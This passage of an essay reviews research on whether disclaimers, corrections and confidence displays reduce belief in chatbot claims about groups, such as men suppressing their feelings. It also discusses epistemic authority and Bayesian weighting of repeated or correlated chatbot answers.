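The early warning cut the gain from repetition from about 31 percentage points to 12, while the late one had no effect. Jalbert and colleagues had expected the late warning to fail, because by then people had read the statements without suspicion, and asking whether a statement is true already implies that it might not be. In the first experiment, with 220 students, an early warning still halved the gain three to six days later. In the third, a warning that "some" statements were false worked as well as one that "half" were. PsyPost's *new psychology research reveals the insidious nature of bullshit* describes a more recent study in which warnings before reading also reduced the effect.

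The early warnings lowered belief in repeated statements whether they were true or false, so people did not get better at telling the two apart. This was still some improvement, because repetition had given people no good reason to believe either kind more. The researchers had also chosen statements that people could hardly judge, so people had little relevant knowledge that a warning could prompt them to use.

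Warnings need to come early, which is difficult with familiar stereotypes. Most adults had heard that men suppress their feelings long before any chatbot could warn them, and repetition raised belief even when Mattavelli and colleagues openly presented sentences as stereotypes. A warning is more likely to work against a new slander. Its position on the screen may matter too, since many readers see a notice below a chatbot's answer only after they have read the claim.

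Warnings about repetition may not remove the credibility a claim gains from a chatbot's other statements. In *Warning and contextual mechanisms in the illusory truth effect*, people found unfamiliar statements more credible among obviously true ones than among obviously false ones, whether or not the statements were repeated. Warnings reduced only the credibility gained from repetition. A stereotype could also seem more credible when it appears among a chatbot's many correct facts.

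### When only some claims carry a warning

A warning on one claim can make its neighbours more believable. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, show that this can follow from sound reasoning. Suppose a reader gives a headline a probability *p* of being true, and thinks that fact-checkers examine a share *c* of all headlines and put a warning on every false one they find. If they never make mistakes, a headline without a warning is true with probability

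*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*))

If half of all headlines are true, and fact-checkers examine half of all headlines and mark the false ones, an unmarked headline has a 67 per cent chance of being true. If they examine only a tenth, the chance is 53 per cent. The reader goes wrong only if she overestimates how much the fact-checkers examine. If they also mark the headlines they find to be true, an unmarked headline is one that nobody has examined, and its chance of being true is 50 per cent, the same as for any headline.

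The experiments mostly supported this. In the first, 5,271 Americans judged 24 headlines, and some of them saw a note on half of the false headlines saying that fact-checkers disputed the story. On a scale from 0 to 1, the note lowered the perceived accuracy of those headlines from 0.220 to 0.187. Ratings rose to 0.229 for false headlines without the note, and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. Of the participants asked about the unmarked headlines, 21.5 per cent thought that fact-checkers had verified them.

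These changes are small, and the notes helped overall, because average belief in false headlines fell while belief in true ones rose. Whether notes help depends on how many false headlines get one. If belief in unmarked headlines still rose by the same amount, putting notes on fewer than about a fifth of the false headlines would do more harm than good. But the rise would probably be smaller, since readers who seldom see a note have less reason to think that somebody has checked the rest.

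In the second experiment, Pennycook and colleagues put a red "FALSE" stamp on three-quarters of the false headlines and asked 1,568 people what they would share. People were willing to share 16.1 per cent of the stamped headlines and 36.2 per cent of the unstamped false ones, compared with 29.8 per cent of false headlines when there were no stamps. They were more willing to share the unstamped false headlines even though the researchers had explained that unstamped headlines might be unchecked. Stamping still reduced willingness to share false headlines overall, to about 21 per cent. When the researchers also stamped three-quarters of the true headlines "TRUE", the advantage of unstamped headlines reversed slightly.

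A chatbot that flagged stereotypes could run into the same problem. It would probably flag "women are bad at maths" more often than "men suppress their feelings", and readers might take the missing flag as approval of the second claim. Marking true claims as true is a poor remedy, because a generic claim can be true on one reading and false on another.

People may stop paying attention to a notice that appears on every answer. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* raises this possibility and suggests varying the notice or showing it only when errors are likely. Its participants saw the reminder at most four times, whereas a regular chatbot user may see such a reminder thousands of times. Designers face a trade-off, however, because showing a notice on only some answers may make the others seem more credible.

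Direct evidence that people stop noticing AI disclaimers is weak. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, asked 52 people to rate short pieces of advice with a disclaimer in various positions or with none. Position did not significantly affect how much people said the disclaimer influenced them. But people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, so the question cannot have measured influence very well. One participant said the disclaimer increased their confidence because it made the AI seem aware of its limits. If many readers react like this, disclaimers could make chatbots more persuasive.

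### Correcting a single claim

Corrections can work after exposure, when a warning that some claims are false comes too late. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, for example, a later rebuttal more than undid the belief in conspiracy theories that a chatbot had created. Someone who already wonders whether a claim is true learns much more from being told that it is false than from being told that some claims are.

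The effect of a correction depends on how much people trust its source. In *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, participants expected an automated fact checker to be right about 70 per cent of the time. After it had corrected a claim, their belief in the claim still closely followed their earlier views on the issue. The researchers see this as biased assessment, but some of this pattern would appear even without bias. If a checker that is right 70 per cent of the time rates a claim false, someone who was 50 per cent sure of the claim should drop to 30 per cent, while someone who was 90 per cent sure should drop only to 79 per cent.

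Labels on AI-generated pictures can partly correct belief in what the pictures imply. In two experiments reported in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, they lowered that belief by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. AI labels on text usually change belief less, probably because a photograph serves as evidence that something happened until a label removes that evidence, while a sentence about men provides no such evidence to begin with.

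A correction usually has to mention the claim it corrects, which might help to spread that claim. Schwarz, Newman and Leach (2016), in *Making the truth stick & the myths fade*, warn that repeating a falsehood to debunk it can make people more likely to believe it later. The truth effect gives one reason, since a reader who sees a claim about men corrected may forget the correction and remember only that the claim sounds familiar.

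Most of the evidence here suggests that warnings and corrections reduce belief rather than strengthen it. In the headline experiments, people believed headlines less when they were marked as disputed, especially when the headlines suited their politics. Pennycook and colleagues also note that several later studies failed to repeat an earlier finding that a correction about weapons in Iraq had strengthened belief among conservatives. Those results do not show what happens once people have had time to forget. But in the AI conversations, people discussed antisemitic conspiracy theories at length, and about half of the fall in belief remained five weeks later.

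The worry is more serious for a slander that readers have never heard, because the correction would introduce them to it. Nobody seems to have tested this with stereotypes. A cautious approach is to leave obscure slanders alone and to correct familiar ones as Schwarz and colleagues advise, by making the true information as easy to take in as possible. In the case of the invented survey, one could write that 40 per cent of men are open with colleagues about their feelings. This counters the impression that nearly all men hide their feelings, and does so without repeating it, but it does not address the claim about men's nature.

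## Whether displays of uncertainty help

Unlike a general disclaimer, an uncertainty display shows the system's confidence in a particular answer. If that confidence is lower for false claims than for true ones, the display could reduce belief in the false ones without requiring someone to check each claim beforehand, as corrections do.

Suppose Anna asks whether men hide their feelings at work more than women do. A display could take four forms:

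1. A percentage: "Yes (85 per cent confident)."
2. Hedged wording: "I'm not sure, but probably yes."
3. A range: "Between 50 and 70 per cent of men do."
4. Disagreement among repeated answers: the system answers ten times, and Anna sees seven yeses and three noes.

A developer can get the percentage in several ways. A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability, so the developer can read off the probability of "yes". The developer can also ask the model to rate its own answer. The instructions in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), for example, called for a whole number from 0 to 100 and defined 70 as moderately confident. Or the developer can ask the same question several times and count how many of the answers agree.

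### Calibration

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. To check this, researchers sort its answers by stated confidence and count the right ones in each group. Here are two invented systems that each answered 400 questions:

| Stated confidence | Number of answers | Right, system A | Right, system B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 60% | 55% |
| 80% | 100 | 80% | 65% |
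| 95% | 200 | 95% | 75% |

System A is calibrated and system B is overconfident. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each row. For system B it is (100 × 5 + 100 × 15 + 200 × 20) / 400 = 15 percentage points.

A calibrated display of uncertainty is useful only if it also shows higher confidence for right answers than for wrong ones. A system that is right 80 per cent of the time could put "80 per cent" on every answer and have no calibration error, but a user would learn no more from it than from a disclaimer. Researchers measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust;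 Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts typical values for factual questions at 0.70 to 0.85. In one of its examples, cutting a model's errors from 25 to 5 per cent would require withholding more than half of its correct answers.

### What readers infer without a display

Readers tend to overestimate how sure a chatbot is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), people in the United States read questions that a language model had answered and explained, then estimated the probability that each answer was right. The models' internal confidence, which participants could not see, distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78, while participants' estimates reached only about 0.59 to 0.60. Longer explanations made participants more confident in an answer but no better at spotting wrong ones.

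*Illusions of Confidence in Artificial Systems* found that observers consistently attributed more confidence to an AI than to a human who behaved identically. The gap was smaller for judgements about emotions and depended on what observers already believed about the agents' abilities. A flatly stated stereotype may therefore seem more certain coming from a chatbot than from a person, though the difference may be smaller for a stereotype about men's feelings.

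Steyvers and colleagues then had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers adjusted their estimates of how likely the model was to be right accordingly. When the researchers kept only the ratings for which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, these estimates were more accurate than they had been with ordinary explanations. Participants could then better judge when to doubt the model, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. They chose the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of those questions.

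### Hedged wording

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine and let them search the internet. Most participants also saw answers from an AI, half of which were wrong. In two groups, half of the AI's answers included a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but").

| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI | Final answer right | Willing to use the system (1–5) |
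|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 74.2% | – |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI with "I'm not sure, but" | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| AI with "It's not clear, but" | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |

The first-person hedge raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points and lowered trust. The impersonal hedge did not significantly change either, compared with no hedge. Even with the first-person hedge, people were only about as accurate as they would have been without the AI.

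The hedges helped even though they were assigned to answers at random and so gave no information about which answers were wrong. They seem to have worked by making people check. In the first-person group, participants reported relying on their own internet search for 34 per cent of the hedged answers and 23 per cent of the others. They may also have become more cautious about answers without a hedge. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, people in this group got 44 per cent of the questions right, compared with 33 per cent in the group that never saw a hedge.

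In the first-person group, a hedge raised participants' accuracy by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong (from 43.6 to 52.0 per cent) and lowered it by 3 points when the AI was right (from 92.2 to 89.2). These figures are rather imprecise, but if they held for other systems, hedging at random would do more harm than good once the AI was right more than about 74 per cent of the time. A chatbot that is usually right therefore needs to hedge on the answers most likely to be wrong, which depends on how well its confidence matches its accuracy.

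The choice of words matters too. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases. They did so 4 per cent of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 per cent after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84 per cent after "I'm pretty confident it's", although the last two phrases mean almost the same thing.

### Labels, percentages and highlighted words

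Confidence labels help when they are accurate but can do harm when they are not. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles, see advice from a simulated AI, and revise their answers. The advice was right half the time and was labelled as high, medium or low confidence. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the label fitted the advice (high and right, or low and wrong) and by 2 points when it did not.

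All the advice carried a label, so the experiment cannot show whether labels are better than no label. The medium label is the closest to a neutral comparison. Fregosi and colleagues calculated a score for appropriate reliance, roughly the share of cases in which people used good advice and resisted bad advice. The score was 0.47 with fitting labels, 0.43 with medium ones and 0.25 with misleading ones. The puzzles differed between these sets, but the scores suggest that, compared with a medium label, a misleading label lowers appropriate reliance much more than a fitting label raises it.

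Real systems cannot guarantee that their uncertainty labels match the accuracy of their answers. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested uncertainty scores from a language model. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, and half of the answers were wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the answer, another saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and a third saw the uncertain words highlighted in red. None of the displays significantly changed participants' accuracy, which was 66 per cent without a display and between 62 and 65 per cent with one.

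Most of the displays' other effects were unwelcome. Highlighting words made people agree with the AI more often (73 against 67 per cent). Scores for each step led people to click on fewer links and search the internet less, perhaps because the detail made checking seem unnecessary. The scores for steps and for whole answers lowered people's confidence in their own answers, but not in the AI.

These results do not flatly contradict those of Kim and colleagues. Villavicencio and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a doubling of the odds of a given response, but the first-person hedge had raised the odds of a right answer by only about half. With 48 people per group, their study could easily have missed a gain of that size. Villavicencio and colleagues also suspect that the model's confidence scores were too high to be of much use.

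In a much larger experiment, *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues showed each of 5,151 American AI users one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or medicine. Participants who saw a high confidence indicator rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5, while those who saw a low one rated it at 3.62 (*d* ≈ 0.17). The effect did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers, so a high confidence indicator made false answers more believable too. Confidence displays may also influence doctors. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer diagnosis, found that low AI confidence reduced trust in the AI and agreement with it, while high confidence slightly worsened performance.

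Kim and colleagues cite one encouraging study, by Prabhudesai and colleagues, in which showing people a picture of the range of possible values for a house, instead of one estimate, made them slow down and think more analytically.

The evidence on showing people several answers to the same question is mixed. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), people relied less on an AI when its answers were inconsistent, especially if they had just watched a video that presented language models as machines. But *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025) found that showing several answers side by side had no significant effect on how people saw the system. Some participants took disagreement as a sign of broad knowledge, and they welcomed it more when they had asked for advice. People who ask an AI about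 men and women might likewise see conflicting answers as interesting perspectives.

### Confidence in what?

Even a perfectly calibrated percentage can mislead a reader who does not know what it refers to. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users about a percentage shown beneath an answer. Some thought it was the probability that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or a measure of how closely the answer followed its source. One took high confidence to mean that the AI had double-checked. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

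A confidence figure is even more ambiguous when the claim is about a group. "Men suppress their feelings (95 per cent confident)" could mean that men almost certainly hide their feelings more than women on average, that 95 per cent of men hide them, or that a particular man, such as Daniel, almost certainly does. People who read a generic statement about an unfamiliar animal often conclude that nearly every member has the trait, and a 95 beside the statement would seem to confirm this.

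These readings can differ greatly. In a hypothetical study, 135 men and 135 women fill in a questionnaire about hiding their feelings. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation, and the men's average is 0.2 standard deviations higher (*d* = 0.2).

How sure should a system be that men's average really is higher? The standard error, which measures how far an estimate of *d* typically strays by chance, is about

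√(2 / 135) ≈ 0.122

The observed difference is 0.2 / 0.122 ≈ 1.64 standard errors above zero. About 95 per cent of a bell curve lies below the point 1.64 standard deviations above its mean, so a system that starts with a flat prior should assign a probability of about 95 per cent to men in general having the higher average.

Now pick one man and one woman at random. The man's score minus the woman's is 0.2 on average, but the differences between such pairs have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41. The probability that the man scores higher is the share of a bell curve that lies below

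0.2 / 1.41 ≈ 0.14

which is 56 per cent. In the other 44 pairs out of 100, the woman scores higher.

Better evidence widens the gap between the system's confidence that a difference exists and the chance that a man outscores a woman. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women produced the same *d*, the system could be more than 99.99 per cent sure that the difference exists, but the man would still score higher in only 56 out of 100 random pairs of a man and a woman. If there are as many men as women, knowing Daniel's sex raises the best estimate of his score from the overall average to just 0.1 standard deviations above it.

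A useful display would show the uncertainty in the size of the difference. For the smaller survey it could read: "Men scored slightly higher on average. In 100 random pairs of a man and a woman, the man would score higher in about 56, and probably between 49 and 62. The survey does not show why." The range includes 50, which would mean no difference, because a sample of 270 people is too small to rule that out. This wording is longer than "95 per cent confident", and nobody seems to have tested whether chatbot users would read it or understand it better. But it keeps readers from applying the average to Daniel, and it does not suggest that the difference is innate.

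### Confident bias

The system's evidence so far has been a sound survey, but a language model's confidence usually comes from a much less orderly collection of text. Suppose that 90 out of every 100 sentences on the subject in its training text describe men as the ones who hide their feelings, and 10 describe women. A model that learned this pattern exactly would give "men" a probability of 0.9. That number would accurately reflect both the model's confidence and the text, but if the writers were all repeating the same stereotype, it would show only how common the stereotype was among them.

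Later training can change these probabilities but may not remove the bias. If the people who rate a model's answers share a stereotype, they have no reason to mark down answers that repeat it.

Repeated answers have the same weakness, because they all come from one model. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) examined nine factual errors by a DeepSeek model and eight by Sonnet. For four of the DeepSeek errors and two of the Sonnet errors, three further answers all supported the error. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) suggests that widespread misconceptions in the training data may cause such consistent errors, but did not test this.

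A model can also be confident because a question looks familiar. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026), some questions used a common word in a new sense that the model had not been told about. Three signals of the model's uncertainty had AUCs between 0.46 and 0.56 on these questions, so they identified errors about as well as chance. A stereotype could produce equally confident answers, although these experiments did not involve stereotypes. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that comparing different models helps expose confident mistakes, but this would work for a stereotype only if some of the models had not learned it.

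Good overall calibration can hide this kind of bias. Suppose a system marks 1,000 answers as 95 per cent certain and gets 950 right. Forty of the answers concern social groups, and 20 of those are wrong. The other 960 include only 30 errors, so the display is perfectly calibrated across all 1,000 answers even though it greatly overstates the system's accuracy on social groups. Testing those 40 answers separately would expose the problem, but only if someone could tell which were right. There is no agreed answer for a generic claim such as "men suppress their feelings".

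Researchers can avoid that difficulty by asking questions whose answers nobody could know. *BBQ* (2021) asked about individuals from various social groups, with accompanying text that did not settle the answer. Models of the time answered at most 67.5 per cent of these questions correctly, and up to 77 per cent of their errors followed a stereotype. Those models are old, but the method would work for testing current displays of uncertainty. For example, a system told only that Daniel is a man should show low confidence about what he feels.

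### Displays on prejudiced claims

No study seems to have tested whether an uncertainty display changes belief in a prejudiced claim. The experiments on hedges and labels used questions about medicine, trivia, gardening and logic, which had plainly right or wrong answers. The closest evidence comes from the parole experiment in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, which tested explanations of an AI's fairness, not displays of its confidence. Decisions became fairer, but the explanations did not significantly change how often people agreed with the AI (57 per cent with explanations and 59 per cent without) or how confident they felt.

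A plain percentage may backfire. If a chatbot hedges on unfamiliar truths and states familiar stereotypes with 95 per cent confidence, readers will be led to doubt the truths rather than the stereotypes. A fair test would tell some readers the average difference between men and women in hiding their feelings, labelled "95 per cent confident", and tell others that the man hides his feelings more in 56 out of 100 pairs of one man and one woman. It would then ask both groups what share of men hide their feelings, whether men do so by nature, and how likely a particular man, Daniel, is to be hiding his.

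## How much weight a machine's word about a group deserves

Experiments can measure how much people believe a machine, but not how much they should. Philosophers debated the same question about human experts long before chatbots existed. Suppose Anna's chatbot tells her that men suppress their feelings by nature, and she has reasons to doubt it. She could set those reasons aside and believe the chatbot, or she could weigh its answer alongside them as one more piece of evidence.

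### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

An epistemic authority is someone much better placed than oneself to find the truth about a subject, as a doctor is about a rash. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds that an authority's word should replace one's own reasons, so that one still remembers those reasons but no longer weighs them. This view is called preemptionism. Lackey's *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018) repeats Zagzebski's example of a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it, without weighing the law against being late. On this view, a person may treat someone as an authority if she conscientiously judges that believing him is more likely to lead her to the truth than working the matter out herself. Zagzebski's *Trust in Others and Self-Trust* (2017) explains that being conscientious means using one's faculties as well as one can to get the truth.

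The main argument for preemptionism comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose a doctor is right about rashes more often than Anna is. Anna errs as rarely as the doctor when she follows him, but as often as she always did when her own reasons lead her to overrule him. She can therefore match his record only by never overruling him. Zagzebski adds guessing studies in which a green light flashes 75 per cent of the time and a red one the rest. Rats always choose green and are right 75 per cent of the time. People choose green in about 75 per cent of the rounds, so they are right in only about 62.5 per cent (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

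Lackey thinks experts are advisers, like an expert witness whose testimony jurors weigh with everything else they hear. She points out that Raz's argument supports agreeing with the doctor but not discarding one's other reasons, since Anna could give the doctor's word so much weight that it always outweighs them. Anna would do even better if she followed the doctor except when she knew he was wrong. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, replies that laypeople are seldom in a position to know when an expert is wrong, and that they are often certain about things they have got wrong themselves.

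The two accounts also differ when the authority agrees with the layperson. Jäger (2022), in the handbook chapter *Epistemic Authority*, recounts Katherine Dormandy's argument that an authority's belief together with an independent reason supports a claim better than the authority's belief alone, so discarding the reason would waste it. Preemptionists answer that the authority has probably taken the reason into account already, so Anna would be counting it twice. Both points seem right to me in different cases. Lackey's earlier paper *To preempt or not to preempt* rejects any policy of always adding the authority's belief to one's own reasons or always replacing them with it.

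### When an authority says something bigoted

In Lackey's test case, a churchgoer regards her pastor as an authority on morals, and he tells her that women are morally inferior to men. If his word replaces her own reasons, everything she knows about the moral capacities of men and women no longer counts, and it is rational for her to believe him. White supremacists could defend their beliefs in the same way. Someone raised among them may conscientiously judge that the group's teachers are the best guide to the truth, because the group gave her the beliefs she uses to judge.

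Zagzebski replies that an outrageous statement can show that the speaker is not an authority. If a doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour, the patient should stop trusting the doctor. Lackey objects that the patient can recognise the prescription as outrageous only by comparing it with what she already knows about pills, so she is still weighing evidence.

In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann defends preemptionism more carefully. He compares hearing an authority's word to learning that a red light is shining on some objects. The objects still look red, but that is no longer a reason to think they are red. Similarly, the pastor's statement can still feel outrageous to the churchgoer even though her reasons against it no longer count. Grundmann adds that an authority displaces only reasons that belong to the authority's field and that the authority has presumably considered. The churchgoer may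 still notice that the pastor contradicts himself, that his claim conflicts with another discipline, or that most other moral experts disagree with him.

This spares a churchgoer from having to believe her pastor if she has access to other opinions. Grundmann accepts that in an isolated village, where nobody has heard of a dissenting expert, she ought to believe the pastor, because rational beliefs can be false. Jäger suggests instead that an authority must really be better placed to know, not merely seem so, which would exclude racists and confused pastors. But he admits that this doesn't help people who pick the wrong authority.

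I think Lackey's account handles the pastor better, because it lets what he says count against him. Its advantage is smaller in the isolated village, where a churchgoer who weighs all her evidence will be weighing what other villagers told her, and may end up agreeing with the pastor anyway. Weighing more evidence protects people only if some of it comes from outside the circle that misinforms them. Most chatbot users do have such evidence. Anna has known many men, and the chatbot's claim does not take her experience of them into account.

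### Whether a machine can be an authority

According to a review of her book *Epistemic Authority*, Zagzebski defines authority broadly enough to include even thermometers and GPS systems. The philosopher Rico Hauswald wants to extend the idea to language models. According to *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (Mizrahi, 2025), Hauswald holds that deferring to a model means treating its outputs as indicators of the truth, strong enough to justify believing what they suggest. On this view, the outputs deserve such treatment if they are reliably related to the truth, even if the model doesn't believe or understand anything.

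Mizrahi gives two arguments against this. The first is that if a language model is a "bullshit machine", which produces text without regard to its truth, its outputs deserve no special respect. The second is that a model can't take responsibility for what it produces, as an authority should. In the title of a 2026 reply in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, Hauswald asks why there should not be reliable bullshit machines. That seems a fair question, since a thermometer can be reliable without any regard for the truth.

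Lack of responsibility is a better reason to doubt a chatbot's claim about a group. Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. The maker of a medical thermometer usually accepts responsibility for its readings. A company that warns that its chatbot can make mistakes accepts much less, and if the chatbot outputs the claim that men suppress their feelings, no one at the company has made that claim.

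Others grant machines a weaker status. In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024) deny that AI systems can be genuine experts. Zurich's Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine adds, in a summary of the paper, that they can hold weak authority in certain contexts. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a thesis on the same problem, proposes answering such questions by treating AIs as if they were human witnesses, without claiming that they are.

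Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, gives the most usable account. He thinks that some AI systems could be authorities, but that their outputs should add to the user's reasons, not replace them. The usual objections to preemptionism become more serious with AI, in his view, because a system's good record can make it look infallible and because it gives few signs of going wrong, such as hesitation. Users should defer to a system with an established advantage unless one of four things is true:

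- the claim lies outside the field in which people have tested the system
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees
- the user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider

Lange concludes that few current systems qualify as authorities, and names medical imaging programs with rigorous clinical testing as coming close. A chatbot's remark about the nature of men falls far short of that standard. One would suspect systematic bias in it, and Anna has reasons of her own. But declining to defer to an answer doesn't mean ignoring it, and Lange's conditions do not determine how much an answer should count when the system is not an authority.

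### The likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule gives the amount. Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.2 means odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. When new evidence arrives,

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after considering it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here the evidence is that the system asserts the claim, so the ratio is the share of true claims of this kind that the system would assert, divided by the share of false ones it would assert.

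Suppose Anna gives the claim about men's nature a probability of 0.2. The table shows where she should end up with three invented systems:

| Asserts true claims | Asserts false claims | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 69% |
| 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 27% |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 20% |

With the system in the top row, her odds rise from 0.25 to 2.25, which is a probability of 2.25 / 3.25 = 0.69. The system in the middle row asserts 60 per cent of false claims when they fit a stereotype. It asserts as many true claims as the first, but its assertion is very weak evidence because Anna would probably have read the same sentence even if it were false. The system in the bottom row asserts whatever people commonly say about men, so its answer should not change her odds.

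The same chatbot can belong in different rows for different subjects. If it is excellent on train times and chemistry, and Anna applies that record to a stereotype, she will give the claim a probability of 69 per cent when 27 per cent is warranted. Often she will not know which row applies. If she thinks the top and middle rows are equally likely, she should average their shares of false claims, which gives 35 per cent, rather than their final probabilities. The ratio is then 0.9 / 0.35 = 2.6, and the probability of the claim is 39 per cent.

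The rule also settles part of the dispute over whether a machine's answer should replace a person's own evidence or be added to it. If the chatbot's answer already makes full use of an article that Anna has read, the article has a likelihood ratio of 1 once she knows the answer, as preemptionists say. If she has evidence that the chatbot lacked, that evidence still has its own ratio. Say her experience of men is three times as probable if the claim is false, and she did not allow for it in her prior. Including it lowers her odds after hearing from the reliable system from 2.25 to 0.75, and her probability from 69 to 43 per cent.

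In *Can you tell I used ChatGPT?*, Karabelnicoff and Madsen (2025) showed 232 professionals workplace emails in which one employee advised another. Participants estimated, before and after reading each exchange, how likely the recipient was to follow the advice. A reliable sender raised the change in their estimates by about 21 points out of 100, and a strong argument raised it by about 19. A note that ChatGPT had edited the email lowered it by about 7, a flat discount that did not detectably alter the influence of reliability or argument. The study did not test whether 7 points is the right discount. A sensible discount would depend on the subject, and for an edited email it might well be zero.

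### When several machines agree

Anna might ask the middle system in the table the same question five times to make sure. If its answer never varies, the four extra answers have a likelihood ratio of 1, because she could have predicted them from the first. Her probability stays at 27 per cent.

If she mistakes the five answers for independent ones, she will multiply the ratio by itself:

1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 7.59

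Her odds become 0.25 × 7.59 = 1.90, and her probability rises to 65 per cent. Nearly all of that rise comes from counting one witness five times. Pillai and Fazio's experiments suggest that people would find this mistake hard to avoid, since participants could barely tell whether three reports came from one person or three.

Asking five chatbots is better than asking one only if they can go wrong separately. Their answers are independent if, once we know whether the claim is true, one chatbot's answer gives no further information about another's. Chatbots trained on much the same text do not meet this condition, because they may all have learned any stereotype the text repeats.

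Even a small chance of a common source matters a great deal. Suppose there is one chance in ten that all the chatbots took their answer from the same body of text, in which case they answer as one, and nine chances in ten that they are fully independent. Each of them asserts 90 per cent of true claims and 60 per cent of false ones, as before. If *k* chatbots all assert the claim, the likelihood ratio is

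(0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9^*k*) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6^*k*)

Starting from 20 per cent again, Anna should reach these probabilities:

| Chatbots that all agree | Certainly independent | One chance in ten of a common source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 27% |
| 5 | 65% | 54% |
| 8 | 86% | 61% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 45% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 28% |

In the right-hand column, agreement among chatbots adds weight to a claim up to a point, after which the weight starts to fall. Fifty independent chatbots that each miss a tenth of true claims would all affirm a given true claim only about 0.5 per cent of the time (0.9 to the power of 50). If all fifty do agree, they most likely share a source, and their agreement then deserves only as much weight as one chatbot's word.

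The same reasoning applies to popular opinion. Grundmann notes that if 1,000 laypeople, each only slightly better than chance at mental arithmetic, independently get the same answer to a sum, they outweigh an expert who is right 90 per cent of the time. If each layperson is right 51 per cent of the time, 55 would be enough. But people learn stereotypes from one another instead of working them out independently, and a chatbot trained on what they wrote is not an independent source either.

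Disagreement can be more informative than agreement. A system that asserts 60 per cent of false stereotypes and 90 per cent of true ones fails to assert 40 per cent of the false ones and 10 per cent of the true ones. If it denies that men suppress their feelings by nature, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25, and Anna's probability that the claim is true drops from 20 to 6 per cent. One such denial outweighs three independent assertions. A user who wants a second opinion is therefore better off with a source that could have disagreed, such as a national survey with its own data.

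### What calibrated deference requires

Calibrated deference means giving a source's word the weight that its reliability on that kind of claim warrants. The arithmetic above works only under four conditions:

1. Anna must know how reliable the system is on this kind of claim. An overall score will not do, because it mixes stereotypes with train times.
2. If she counts several answers, they must be independent, or she must know roughly how dependent they are.
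3. Somebody must be able to check such claims by other means. Otherwise nobody can find out what share of the false ones the system asserts.
4. The claim must be precise enough to be true or false. A generic such as "men suppress their feelings" has several readings, so there is no fact about how often the system asserts it when it is false.

The last condition is the easiest for an ordinary user to meet. Anna can ask what share of men and what share of women hide their feelings from colleagues, in which country, and according to which survey. If the chatbot names a survey, she can look it up. Her belief then depends on the survey, and the chatbot has only helped her find it. If it can't name one, or the survey turns out not to exist, she has learned something about the chatbot's reliability.

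She can also get a rough idea of the chatbot's bias by asking in one conversation why men suppress their feelings, and in another why women do. If it confidently explains both, it would have given an explanation whatever the facts were, so its explanation has a likelihood ratio near 1. This test can detect a chatbot that agrees with everybody, but not one that has firmly learned the stereotype, because that chatbot will accept the claim about men and reject the one about women.

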